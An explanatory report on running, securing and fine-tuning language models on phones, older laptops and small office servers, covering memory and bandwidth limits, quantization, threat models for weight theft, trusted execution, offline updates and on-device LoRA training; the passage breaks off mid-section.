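# Running, protecting and fine-tuning AI models on phones, older devices and small servers

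## What a model needs from a device, and who might attack it there

On-device AI means running a trained AI model on hardware that the user holds or owns, such as a phone, a laptop or a small office server, instead of sending each request to a company's data centre. Phones have done this for years with small models that retouch photographs or tell speakers apart in a recording. Language models arrived later. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI on phones, gives the example of Google's Gemma 4 family, which includes two variants for mobile devices. When a model runs locally, the user's data can stay on the device and the feature works without a network.

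A model consists of its weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and an architecture, which determines how a program combines those numbers with an input. Anyone who has both can run the model. Running a trained model to get an output is called inference. For inference on a phone, the developer has to put the weights on the phone, which gives them to a stranger.

### One prompt on its way through a phone

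In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave several devices the same 258-token prompt twenty times in a row, asking for a long essay on consciousness. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, has about 1.5 billion weights and fits into less than 1 GB after quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Quantization saves memory and time but reduces quality somewhat. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model to about a quarter of its size.

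Before the user types anything, an iPhone 16 Pro, one of the devices in the test, has to load the model. It copies the weights from flash storage, which keeps its contents when the power is off, into working memory (RAM), which is far faster. The inference software may also have to generate code for the particular chip. According to *Mobile AI is different* (2026), an essay by a developer of mobile models, this step sometimes takes more than a minute.

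The phone first processes all the prompt's tokens at once. This phase, called prefill, multiplies large matrices together, so its speed depends mainly on how many calculations the chip can do per second. For every token, each layer also computes intermediate results that all later tokens will need, and the phone stores these in the KV cache to avoid computing them again. Prefill takes up most of the time to first token, which is the wait between sending a prompt and seeing the first piece of the answer. On the iPhone, that wait averaged just under half a second.

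Decoding comes next and produces the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip rereads the weights and the KV cache but does little arithmetic with each number it fetches. Decoding speed therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can travel between RAM and the processor. The iPhone took 32 seconds on average to write its essay of 819 tokens. The KV cache grows with each token, and someone who obtains it can learn what the conversation was about.

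A phone chip has three processors that can do this work, and all three share the same RAM. The CPU, the general-purpose processor, runs the operating system and the app and handles irregular tasks best. The GPU, built for graphics, does many simple calculations in parallel. The NPU, or neural processing unit, accelerates the dense matrix arithmetic of neural networks. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured all three on a Xiaomi 15, a phone from 2024. The NPU reached about 16 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the GPU about 2.5 trillion, and the CPU less than 0.4 trillion. But the CPU and GPU read from RAM at 57–60 GB/s, while the NPU reached only 39.7 GB/s on its direct path.

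On a OnePlus 15, a 2025 phone, the fastest NPU software in the study processed a prompt (the prefill stage) for the same Qwen model at 1,464 tokens per second, against 300 for the open-source program llama.cpp on the CPU. In decoding, the CPU was faster, at 56 tokens per second against the NPU's 23, and used about a third of the energy per token. The software matters as much as the chip here, since llama.cpp's own NPU version left the chip's matrix unit idle and reached only 115 tokens per second in prefill.

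NPUs sometimes decode faster than CPUs. *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found neither consistently faster across models. The measurements by Cai and colleagues also include an exception to the CPU's lead, a model with 7 billion weights that decoded at 16.8 tokens per second on the OnePlus's NPU and 14.3 on its CPU once the NPU software also stored intermediate results in a more compact form.

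### A current phone, an older device and an office server

Apple (2026) states that the A20 Pro chip in its newest phone, the iPhone 18 Pro, has 50 percent more memory bandwidth than the previous year's A19 Pro, but gives no figure in GB/s. Notebookcheck's *Apple A20 Pro debuts with 7-core GPU, 32-core Neural Engine* connects the gain with leaks about a memory interface widened from 64 to 96 bits, which Apple has not confirmed. The only source for the amount of RAM is a third-party listing, 91mobiles' *Apple iPhone 18 Pro 2TB Specifications*, which gives 12 GB. Android Authority reports Qualcomm's claim that its latest flagship NPU for Android phones will support mixture-of-experts models of up to 30 billion weights. Such models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which reduces the bandwidth needed, but the phone still has to store all the weights.

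The examples of older devices here have to be two-year-old flagships, and many phones in daily use are weaker. An office that wants a server can choose among quite different machines. NVIDIA's DGX Spark is a desktop computer with a large memory of moderate speed. Apple's Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra chip has about three times the memory bandwidth, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026). At the top end, a server can hold a card such as the one described in NVIDIA's data sheet *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* (2025).

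| | Current phone | Older phone or laptop | Small office server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | iPhone 18 Pro | iPhone 16 Pro; Galaxy S24 Ultra; Xiaomi 15; laptop with an RTX 4050 graphics card | DGX Spark; Mac Studio M3 Ultra; server with an RTX PRO 6000 card |
| Memory | 12 GB | 8 GB; 12 GB; 16 GB; laptop 16 GB plus 6 GB on the card | 128 GB; up to 96 GB; 96 GB on the card |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.5 times that of the A19 Pro | 57–60 GB/s (Xiaomi 15, CPU and GPU) | 273 GB/s; about 819 GB/s; 1,597 GB/s |
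| Power | 4,288 mAh battery | Phones peak at about 10–12 W; laptop card up to 75 W, about 34 W on battery | Spark has a 240 W supply; RTX PRO 6000 draws up to 600 W |
| Cooling | Vapor chamber, no fan | No fan in the phones; fan in the laptop | Fans |
| Security hardware | Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards keys | Secure Enclave (iPhone); Arm TrustZone (Android); usually a TPM security chip (laptop) | Spark: TPM support, self-encrypting drive; RTX PRO 6000: secure boot, confidential computing |
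| Main sources | Apple; 91mobiles | Tummalapalli and colleagues; Cai and colleagues | NVIDIA; *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* |

The server bandwidth figures are the makers' ratings, whereas the Xiaomi figure is a measurement, so the real gap, though still large, is probably somewhat smaller than the table shows.

An app cannot use all of a phone's memory, either. *Mobile AI is different* estimates that an app can rely on about 2 GB on an 8 GB phone, because the operating system shuts down apps that use too much. Newer devices do not always have more memory. According to the same essay, Google's Pixel 11 Pro has less RAM than the Pixel 10 Pro because memory prices are high. Apple withdrew the 128, 256 and 512 GB versions of the Mac Studio during the 2026 memory shortage.

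Heat is the other limit on phones. In the essay test, the iPhone 16 Pro peaked at 40.5 tokens per second, had slowed sharply by the third run and ended at 23.7. The laptop, running on battery, held about 132 throughout. Apple says a larger vapor chamber, a flat sealed vessel that spreads heat, gives the iPhone 18 Pro up to 40 percent better sustained performance than its predecessor.

The second-to-last row of the table shows that a bigger machine does not always have better protection. The RTX PRO 6000 supports confidential computing, the server industry's term for processing data inside hardware-isolated memory. A reply in the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* confirms that the DGX Spark does not, even though both use NVIDIA's Blackwell graphics technology. A developer who ships a valuable model to a customer's office on a Spark has far more memory than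 on a phone, but the GPU cannot run the model in isolated memory.

### Two secrets with two owners

A device that runs a model can hold two things worth stealing, the developer's weights and the data the model processes for the user. The weights may have cost a great deal to train, and a copy lets a competitor use the model without paying or an attacker study it at leisure for weaknesses. The user's data includes the prompt, the answer and the KV cache, along with any messages or documents that the app adds to the prompt.

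Developers have to protect a model's weights from the owner of the device. Attacks on data usually come from an outsider who has got software onto the device, and the owner is the victim. But the owner can also be the attacker if other people use the device. An employer who runs an office server, for example, may be able to read everything the staff type into it.

A defence that protects the developer's weights may do nothing for the user's data, and vice versa. A phone could hide the weights perfectly from its owner and still leak every prompt to malware. Someone running a freely published model has private data to protect but no secret weights. Research on defences leans towards protecting the developer. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that half of the defences address theft of intellectual property,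 compared with only about a quarter of the attack papers.

### Four attackers

The weakest attacker has only the model file. Anyone can unpack an Android app's installation package on an ordinary computer, and the model is often recognizable by its file extension, such as .tflite for Google's LiteRT software. This attacker can copy an unprotected model, but can't use a properly encrypted one unless the developer left the key in the same package.

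The owner of a rooted device, meaning one whose user or attacker has full control of the operating system, can do much more. He can run the app as intended, follow it with debugging tools while it loads the model, and copy its memory at any moment. If an attempt crashes the phone, he can restart it and try again. He is after the weights, since the prompts on the phone are his own.

Malware that controls the operating system has much the same access to memory as an owner who has rooted their phone, but it runs on somebody else's phone. An ordinary malicious app is a lesser threat because the operating system keeps apps apart. To control the operating system, the attacker first has to find a way in, typically through a flaw in the system. The malware can then capture prompts as the victim types them and answers as they appear, and it can copy the weights. Unlike the rooted owner's tools, it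 can also spread to many phones. Huang and colleagues, who sort attackers by whether they target the input, the stored model or the running process, make a similar distinction. They consider attacks on a running model practical on the attacker's own device but regard access to another user's live session as a much stronger assumption.

The strongest attacker has physical access to the chips. This attacker can remove the flash chip and read it, tap the connections between processor and RAM, disturb the supply voltage to make a security check malfunction, or record how much power the device draws. Huang and colleagues describe one such attack, by Liu and Wang, which inferred a model's architecture from its power consumption without placing any code on the target. An architecture without weights is not a working model, so the attack falls well short of stealing one. Physical attacks also take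 equipment and skill, and must be repeated for each device. This gives users some protection, but gives much less to a developer who ships the same weights to every customer, because one successful extraction yields the whole model.

### Why encrypting the file is not enough

Encryption at rest, the obvious defence, makes stored data unreadable without the key. It works well against an attacker who has only the file, but it fails against the owner of a rooted device, however strong the cipher. The app has to decrypt the weights before running the model, because inference multiplies the input by their actual values. Decoding reads the weights again for each token, so they normally stay in RAM for the whole conversation. Huang and colleagues list several tools that let the app decrypt the weights and then copy them from memory. An app could decrypt one layer at a time and erase it afterwards,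 but a patient owner could still copy every layer in turn.

Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute directly on encrypted data. Tsiatsikas and colleagues include it among the known defences, but it adds a lot of computation, and phones have little computing power to spare.

Office machines have the same problem. In *Does DGX Spark support HW security fuses?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, a developer wants to give a third party a machine whose software they can use but not copy. The reply recommends the drive's built-in encryption, which would protect the data from a thief who removes the drive. But the third party needs the machine switched on, and the drive is then unlocked and the operating system can read its data. Anyone who administers that system can copy the files.

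According to Lenovo's documentation for confidential computing on its servers, traditional methods protect data in storage and on the network but do not fully protect it during processing. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, protects data during processing by keeping it in a hardware-isolated area that the main operating system cannot read. Everything outside the TEE, including that operating system and all ordinary apps, is called the normal world. The developer encrypts the weights under a key that only approved code inside the TEE can obtain. That code decrypts the weights and computes with them in the isolated memory, so an owner who copies the normal world's memory gets only the encrypted version. Phones have TrustZone for this, and some also have protected virtual machines. Intel and AMD build comparable features, TDX and SEV respectively, into server processors.

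The guarantee depends on the trusted computing base, meaning all the code and hardware that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A bug in any part of it can expose the secrets, which is a reason to keep the code in a TEE small. Language models make this harder because they need a lot of memory and run best with a GPU or NPU, which the normal world usually controls. Physical attackers are also a danger if the hardware does not encrypt the isolated part of RAM.

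A TEE that contains only the model protects the developer more than the user. The user normally enters a prompt on a touchscreen and reads the answer on a display, and on an ordinary phone the operating system handles both. Malware that controls the operating system can therefore read the prompt and the answer, however well the TEE protects the inference.

The developer also needs to know that a genuine TEE will receive the key to the weights before releasing it. Attestation provides this evidence through a statement, signed by the hardware, that lets another party check which software is running. Typically, the developer's server sends the device a fresh random number. The device's hardware computes a fingerprint of the software in the TEE, then signs both the fingerprint and the random number with a private key that traces back to the manufacturer. The server verifies the signature, checks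 that the fingerprint matches the approved version, and only then sends the decryption key in a form that only this TEE can open. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old statement.

A valid attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of bugs. Attestation also requires a connection to the verifier. If the device will work offline, the developer has to complete the exchange beforehand, for example at installation, and then rely on the TEE to keep the key.

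## Running language models offline on phones and older computers

A language model can run offline if it fits in the device's free memory and generates text fast enough to be useful. Simple arithmetic is enough to estimate its memory use and speed fairly well.

### Memory and speed for a model with 3 billion weights

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Qwen2.5-3B has 3.09 billion weights, so it takes up 6.18 GB at 16 bits. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, turned this model into a diagnostic aid for African health centres, and their 4-bit file was 1.93 GB. At exactly 4 bits per weight, it would have been 1.55 GB. The file averages about 5 bits because the format keeps some layers at higher precision and stores extra numbers needed to decompress the weights.

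The KV cache and working space need memory in addition to the weights. For an ordinary laptop, Walusimbi and colleagues allowed 400 MB for a cache of 1,024 tokens, 300 MB for the inference software, 200 MB for their application and 900 MB for the operating system. With the weights, the estimated total is about 3,630 MB, but they measured 3,278 MB. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) reports about 2.4 GiB for the 3B model on a OnePlus 12 phone, with room for 4,096 tokens.

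Many phones don't have that much memory free. Shekar, Krishnan and Jain (2026), in *Nexus*, found only 2.7 to 2.9 GB free on an 8 GB phone, a POCO F6, while other apps were open. Their app keeps 450 MB in reserve for the system, so it did not load a model that needed about 2.5 GB. They put the practical limit for a model and its cache below 2.5 GB, somewhat above the 2 GB in *Mobile AI is different*. A 3B model at 4 bits is therefore borderline on an 8 GB phone, and at 8 bits it needs a phone with more memory.

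The second limit is speed. Decoding rereads the weights and the KV cache for every token, so unless the model is a mixture of experts, its speed can't exceed the memory bandwidth divided by their combined size. A measured speed gives a better estimate of that bandwidth than the maker's rating. *Mobile AI Factory* (Li, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 model variants on four Android phones. A 4-billion-weight model in a 4.08 GB file generated up to 13.8 tokens per second on the OnePlus 15, so the phone read about 56 GB/s. On the OnePlus 8 Pro, a flagship from 2020, the same model generated at most 4.8 tokens per second, or about 20 GB/s. For Qwen2.5-3B, those bandwidths give the following maximum speeds, ignoring the KV cache.

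| Precision | Size of the weights | OnePlus 15 (2025) | OnePlus 8 Pro (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 6.18 GB | 9 tokens/s | 3 tokens/s |
| 8 bits | about 3.1 GB | 18 tokens/s | 6 tokens/s |
| 4 bits | 1.93 GB | 29 tokens/s | 10 tokens/s |

Speeds measured on similar hardware are slightly lower. On a Galaxy S25, two other 3B models at 4 bits generated 24 and 26 tokens per second after a 1,000-token prompt, according to Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025).

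A phone's price matters as much as its age. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German-language model with 2.7 billion 8-bit weights that ran at 18 to 21 tokens per second on two flagship chips, but at 4.4 on a mid-range chip, the Snapdragon 7s Gen 3. At that speed, the mid-range chip reads about 12 GB of weights per second, well below the rate of the six-year-old OnePlus flagship.

The cheapest phone that Li and colleagues tested, a Redmi 9A from 2020 with 4 GB of RAM, is barely usable for language models. With llama.cpp, a model with 0.6 billion weights read the prompt at 3.3 tokens per second and wrote at 1.7, so it would take about 78 seconds to read a 256-token prompt. MNN, another inference program, wrote 3.4 times as fast as llama.cpp. No combination of model and software on this phone could read a 256-token prompt and write a 48-token answer in less than 10 seconds.

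Old phones also have old drivers. On the OnePlus 15, prefill ran 5.4 times faster on the GPU than on the CPU, but on the OnePlus 8 Pro it ran 7.4 times slower. The team tried 364 combinations of phone, model, precision, software and processor, and 76 didn't run. The size of the weights explained fewer than half of these failures. The arithmetic above gives an upper limit, but a developer who wants to support old phones has to test on them.

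### Storing weights in groups

Quantization programs usually divide the weights into groups of 16 to 128. Each weight becomes a small integer, and the group shares a scale and often an offset. To get a usable weight back, the inference software multiplies the integer by the scale and adds any offset.

A group of four weights might be −0.30, −0.06, 0.12 and 0.45. Four bits can represent the integers from 0 to 15. The offset is the smallest weight, −0.30, and the scale is the range of 0.75 divided by 15, which is 0.05. Subtracting the offset, dividing by the scale and rounding gives 0, 5, 8 and 15. The software turns these back into −0.30, −0.05, 0.10 and 0.45, so the two middle weights are slightly off. The largest possible error is half the scale, or 0.025. If the last weight were 2.70, the scale would be 0.20 and the largest possible error would be 0.10 for every weight in the group.

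Small groups limit the damage from such outliers but require storing more scales. A 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for every 32 weights add one bit per weight, while a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit.

Two files labelled "4-bit" can differ a good deal. The llama.cpp format tested by Li and colleagues uses a search to find a good scale and offset for each block of 32 weights, and keeps the most sensitive layers at 6 bits. MNN's default method rounds weights to the nearest value in blocks of 64. On a test of sorting requests into 151 categories, a small fine-tuned model scored 0.767 out of 1 in the llama.cpp format and 0.659 with MNN's default. A better method with blocks of 32 raised MNN's score to 0.747.

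At 8 and 6 bits the loss is negligible. Shekar and colleagues found that perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, rose by at most 1.3 percent. At 4 bits, three common methods lowered a 1.7-billion-weight model's score on a science test from 71 percent by between 5.7 and 8.3 points, though with 300 questions the margin of error is about 5 points. Running a few pages of ordinary text through the model before quantizing can reduce the loss, because it identifies the weights that matter most and lets the quantizer preserve them more accurately. In llama.cpp's 4-bit format, this cut the drift from the original model's predictions by about 70 percent without making the file larger.

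The same team also compared ways to use a fixed amount of memory. A model with 1.7 billion weights at 3 bits (860 MB) had a perplexity of 12.9, compared with 16.9 for a model with 360 million weights at 16 bits (724 MB). At 2 bits the larger model lost its advantage. Their rule is to choose the largest model that fits at 3 to 4 bits.

### Ternary and 1-bit models

Some developers use far fewer bits per weight. A ternary weight is −1, 0 or 1 times the group's scale, which takes about 1.58 bits, and a 1-bit weight is only −1 or 1 times the scale. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes ternary and 1-bit versions of a model with 27 billion weights. The model takes 54 GB at 16 bits and 18 GB at 4 bits, compared with 5.9 GB for the ternary version and 3.9 GB for the 1-bit version. The 1-bit version writes 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro. PrismML reports that the 1-bit version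 keeps more than 90 percent of the original's benchmark performance and the ternary version more than 95 percent. PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* reports 98.2 percent for a ternary successor from September 2026.

Model size probably explains much of the contrast with the poor 2-bit results above. *CAT-Q* (2026) covers ternary versions of ten models with 1.7 to 235 billion weights and reports that the loss shrinks as the models grow. *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B Capability, Effective Bit Budget, Storage Compression, and Deployment* (2026) reports that the ternary version of a 4-billion-weight model has a perplexity 30 to 46 percent higher than at 16 bits, and that its score on a test of yes-or-no questions drops from 84.7 to 81.4 percent.

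Average scores can hide larger losses on hard tasks. In *Millie 2*, Krause (2026) compressed a 177-billion-weight model. The original completed 73 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, which require many steps at a computer's command line, and the ternary version completed 58 percent. On difficult science questions, which need only one answer each, the score fell less, from 90 to 84 percent. In Quartz's *PrismML says it compressed a 27-billion-parameter model from 54GB to under 4GB*, PrismML's Babak Hassibi says that factual knowledge degrades sooner than reasoning and coding. That is a problem for an offline assistant, which can't look facts up on the web.

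Storing weights in fewer bits doesn't always speed up a model as much as expected. In server tests by Shekar and colleagues, nine of eleven formats read their weights at 33 to 41 GB/s, but the two most compact read theirs at only 13 to 15 GB/s, probably because the processor spent so long unpacking them. Good code can avoid this slowdown. PrismML's *Announcing 1-bit Bonsai* reports 44 tokens per second for a 1.15 GB model on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, which means reading weights at about 51 GB/s.

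### Why an NPU helps with the prompt

An NPU adds computing power, which is the bottleneck only during prefill. In that phase, the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for every token in the prompt, so it has a lot of arithmetic to do between reads. Each token takes roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Processing a 256-token prompt with Qwen2.5-3B therefore takes about 1.6 trillion operations. At the peak rates that Cai and colleagues measured on the Xiaomi 15, the NPU would need 0.1 seconds, the GPU 0.6 and the CPU about 4.

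Decoding one token takes about 6 billion operations, which the NPU could do in less than half a millisecond and the CPU in about 15 milliseconds. But reading 1.93 GB of weights at 56 GB/s takes 34 milliseconds, so the NPU would spend nearly all its time waiting for data. Many systems therefore use the NPU for prefill, which *Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution* (2025) describes as widespread in industry and research. Some of them run decoding on the CPU.

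The same reasoning applies to processor cores. On the server used by Shekar and colleagues, going from one thread to sixteen raised prompt-reading speed from 29 to 264 tokens per second but didn't make writing faster. Too many threads can even slow a model down. Walusimbi and colleagues got 7.1 tokens per second from a four-core processor with four threads and 4.1 with eight, so their installer tests several settings on each new machine.

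### Reading weights from flash

A model that doesn't fit into RAM can stay in flash storage, but flash is about ten times slower than RAM. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lever*, put the speed of flash at about 5 GB/s. With a model of 8 billion weights on a OnePlus 12, each token took 93 milliseconds of computing and 991 milliseconds of reading from flash.

They address this with speculative decoding. A small model in RAM drafts several tokens, then the large model checks them all in one pass and accepts or rejects each one, so one slow read can yield several tokens. This made generation 2.9 times faster on average than plain reading from flash. With a speedup of that size, the 8-billion-weight model would generate fewer than three tokens per second.

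A mixture-of-experts model is better suited to running from flash storage because each token uses only a small part of it. Each layer of the model that Krause compressed has 512 small networks, called experts. Each token uses ten of them, plus one that is always active. At 3 bits per expert weight, the whole file takes 56.3 GB, yet it runs on an iPhone 18 Pro with 12 GB of RAM. While one layer is computing, the software predicts which experts the next layer will need and starts fetching them. It also favors experts already in RAM over others that match slightly better. In tests on a server, this preference cut the typical number of experts fetched per layer from five to one.

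The phone generated 14.1 tokens per second over the first 128 tokens and 8.8 over an answer of 8,192 tokens. The 3-bit version solved 78.4 percent of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.6 percent for the original. But processing long documents is still slow. Near the end of a million-token document, the phone processed about 61 tokens per second. At that rate, the whole document would take more than four hours. Generating text continuously for an hour with the ternary version used 35 percent of the battery.

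### A model designed around the phone

Liquid AI, a company that develops small models, designed its LFM2 family around these limits from the start. Its researchers assembled candidate architectures from different kinds of layers and ran each one on a Galaxy S24 Ultra and a laptop. They rejected those that exceeded set limits on time to first token, decoding speed or peak memory, and ranked the rest on their combination of quality, speed and memory use. An earlier version of the search had used stand-ins such as cache size, which predicted real speed and memory use poorly.

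The search repeatedly selected architectures with few attention layers. These layers use all the preceding text and need a KV cache. In the 2.6-billion-weight model, 8 of the 30 layers use attention. The others use short convolutions, which combine each token only with its immediate neighbours. With the dimensions in the *LFM2 Technical Report* and 16-bit numbers, the cache for 32,768 tokens takes about 0.5 GB. If all 30 layers used attention, it would take 2 GB.

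The benefit shows in longer conversations. When the prompt grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens on the Galaxy S25, LFM2 slowed from 33.8 to 30 tokens per second, while Llama 3.2 3B slowed from 24.2 to 15.8. LFM2 is faster partly because it has fewer weights, but that doesn't explain why it slows down less.

### Offline systems tested on real hardware

HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation, has built an Android assistant for pregnant women, new mothers and health workers. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, Maurice and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that puts Google's Gemma 4 E2B model and 21,673 clinician-checked question-and-answer passages on the phone. The model determines whether to search the passages, and an ordinary text search returns at most two.

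The team chose Gemma over a smaller Qwen model that was about twice as fast, because Qwen often failed to retain what the user had said earlier. On a scale from 0 to 4 for retaining context, Gemma scored 3.89 and Qwen 2.18. Clinicians accepted 147 of Gemma's 150 answers to single questions and flagged one for a critical error.

On a Samsung phone with 6 GB of RAM, all nine recorded offline requests succeeded. The median wait was 8.6 seconds for the first token and 14.3 seconds for the full answer. More than half of that time went into prefill, which ran on the CPU, so an NPU might help. None of the nine requests searched the package, which would have given the model more text to process. On an emulated phone with 4 GB, the operating system killed Gemma while it was loading, which rules out many of the cheapest phones.

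Aletheia, a tool built by Walusimbi and colleagues at Soroti University in Uganda, runs on laptops with 8 GB of memory and no graphics card. It guides a health worker through follow-up questions, tests and then a likely diagnosis, and each stage takes 40 to 60 seconds. It never opens a network connection after installation. It ranked the correct diagnosis first in eight of ten test cases and in the top three in all ten, but the cases came from the same templates as most of the training data. It scored only 20 percent on recommending tests.

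Aletheia has to filter dangerous requests on the laptop, whereas a cloud service can do this on its servers. A separate program checks each request before it reaches the model and refuses questions about drug doses. It sorted all 21 trial requests correctly. Unlike an instruction in the prompt, this check doesn't depend on the model following instructions, but anyone who controls the laptop can remove it.

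Nexus helps choose a model for a device. A server compares the device's memory, storage and software with a catalogue of models and rules out those that won't fit, then an AI agent ranks the rest. Shekar and colleagues built it after an attempt to run a 7-billion-weight model left a Samsung phone beyond repair, though they have not tried to reproduce the damage. They also tested a 0.8-billion-weight model at 8 bits on a phone and a server. The two devices were both right or both wrong on 171 of 180 questions. The phone answered 70 correctly and the server 73, so the model performed about equally on both, but poorly. During the run the phone slowed from 31 to 21 tokens per second, partly because of heat.

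### Updates, integrity and revocation without a connection

A device that has been offline for a year has only the information its developer had sent by then. This affects how it can check a model file, receive a new one and get notice to stop using an old one.

Aletheia's installer checks that the downloaded model has the right number of bytes and begins with the marker for its file format. These checks catch interrupted downloads, which are common on poor connections, but an attacker can change the weights without changing the file's length. The encrypted connection protects the original download, but not a copy that someone later passes on by USB stick.

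A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does, closes this gap. Nexus ties each download to a version that its operators have inspected, compares the file's hash with the published one and deletes the file if they differ. Its Android and desktop apps check the hash again when the server sends them a model for testing. If the server has quantized the model itself, the publisher's hash no longer applies and the new file needs its own. A matching hash doesn't show that the original was safe, and some backdoors appear only after quantization.

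The device needs to get the hash from a trusted source, since an attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace the hash too. Digital signatures solve this offline. The app contains the developer's public key, and each update comes with a signed note giving its hash and version number. A health worker can then bring the update on a memory card, and the app can verify it. The app should also refuse any version older than the one it has, or an attacker could reinstall a signed model with a known flaw. If the owner has rooted the device, the app can enforce this only by keeping the version number in security hardware that the owner can't reset.

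Aletheia has no mechanism for updates or for returning to an earlier version. Okenla and colleagues keep their medical passages separate from the conversation history, so they can correct the guidance without changing the user's records. A set of corrected passages should also be much easier to deliver than a new model.

Revocation is harder because the message can't reach an offline device. The usual substitute is a licence that expires. With a 30-day licence, the model on a stolen laptop works for at most another 30 days, but a clinic that loses its connection for longer can't use the model either. A user may set the clock back, and the owner of a rooted device can remove the check or copy the weights from memory while the licence is valid. Expiry dates are therefore useful for retiring outdated medical advice on cooperative users' devices, but do little against theft.

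Some offline systems connect occasionally. The maternal-health assistant can store conversations and usage data and send them to a server when the phone is back online, and 46 of 47 recorded acknowledgements confirmed a successful transfer. Developers can learn from these records, but private health questions leave the phone. Aletheia sends nothing and asks for no names, which protects patients better. But if its model gives bad advice, the developers will find out only if a health worker tells them, and they can't withdraw the copies already installed.

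## Fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter model on an iPhone

The offline systems described so far run the weights that their developers shipped. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples. If a phone can do this by itself, the model can learn from the owner's messages, reviews or health records without that data leaving the device. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) reports measurements from complete training runs of a model with 3 billion weights, which lasted several hours on an iPhone 17 Pro. Earlier work on models of this size had timed only single training steps on a phone.

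### Why training needs more memory than inference

Training repeats the same step thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes an example and makes a prediction. The software then computes the loss, a number that measures how far the prediction was from the right answer. The backward pass, or backpropagation, computes the gradient layer by layer, from the last to the first. The gradient shows how much the loss would change if each trainable weight changed slightly, and an optimizer uses it to adjust those weights.

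During inference, the phone can discard most of a layer's intermediate results, called activations, as soon as the next layer has used them. During training, it has to keep them for every layer because the backward pass needs them again. Each trained weight also needs a gradient and, with the common optimizer AdamW, two running averages. At 16 bits, 3 billion weights take 6 GB, and their gradients and running averages take another 18 GB, not counting activations. The iPhone 17 Pro has 12 GB of RAM, and iOS terminates an app that uses more than about 6 GB.

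### Three techniques that make it fit

The first technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), removes nearly all the memory for gradients and optimizer values. It freezes a layer's weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA. For a layer with n inputs and m outputs, W is m × n, B is m × r and A is r × n, where r is a small number called the rank. With 2,048 inputs, 2,048 outputs and rank 8, W has 4,194,304 weights, while A and B have 16,384 each. Training therefore changes 32,768 numbers, 0.8 percent as many as W has.

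BA has the same shape as W but can represent only a limited kind of change. Each row of A matches one pattern in the input, and the corresponding column of B determines how that pattern shifts the output, so rank 8 allows eight such patterns per layer. After training, a developer can add BA to W permanently or keep A and B as a separate file, the LoRA adapter. On the iPhone, the adapter and its optimizer values take only a few megabytes.

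LoRA saves much less computation than memory. Full training needs three large multiplications for each weight matrix W: one in the forward pass, one to carry the gradient back to the previous layer, and one to compute the gradient of W. Freezing W removes only the last. On the iPhone, the adapter's computations took about 4 percent of a training step, and the frozen model took the rest.

The second technique is quantization, used here to store only the frozen weights in 4 bits. The adapter stays at higher precision because training makes changes too small for 4-bit numbers to represent.

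The third is gradient checkpointing, which trades computation time for memory (*The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, 2024). The iPhone's model has 36 blocks of layers. During the forward pass, the phone stores only the input to each block. When the backward pass reaches a block, the phone runs that block forward again from its stored input, computes the gradients and discards the activations before moving on to the previous block. The extra forward pass reduced training speed to between 77 and 85 percent of the speed without checkpointing.

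Without checkpointing, training peaked at 4.7 GB of memory on 256-token examples, and iOS terminated the app on 512-token examples. With checkpointing, training used 2.4 GB on 256-token examples and 4.1 GB on 1,024-token examples. The app also needed Apple's permission for a higher memory limit, because iOS terminated it at 750 tokens under the default limit.

A developer could store fewer inputs by placing a checkpoint only every K blocks, but the phone would then have to hold the activations of K blocks at once. At 1,024 tokens, a stored input takes 8.1 MB and the activations inside a block take 282 MB. Geyko and colleagues fitted their measurements with this formula, in megabytes:

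peak memory = 8.1 × 36/K + 282 × K + 3,610

This gives about 4,180 MB for K = 1, 5,350 MB for K = 6 and 6,180 MB for K = 9, and iOS did terminate the run with nine blocks per checkpoint. On this model, a layer's activations take 35 times as much memory as a stored input. A well-known rule sets the group size to about the square root of the number of layers, which would be six here, but it assumes that the two take equal amounts of memory.

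Even with all three techniques, an eight-billion-parameter model could train only on examples of up to 256 tokens. Just 0.3 percent of the records in the study's user histories were that short.

### A faulty program for the backward pass

The model was SmolLM3-3B, with rank-8 adapters on two of the attention matrices in each block. A server first trained a task adapter on records from many users and merged it into the weights, so the model could already do the task. The phone then trained a second adapter on one person's history. In the long runs, each example was a product review with up to four similar reviews by the same user, and the model had to predict the user's rating from 1 to 5. The phone processed one example per step and went through the history three times.

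With checkpointing, the backward pass should take about twice as long as the forward pass, because it repeats the forward computation and then carries the gradient back. At first, the backward pass took 3.5 to 4.2 times as long on examples of 250 tokens or more. The cause was in MLX, Apple's open-source software for running and training models.

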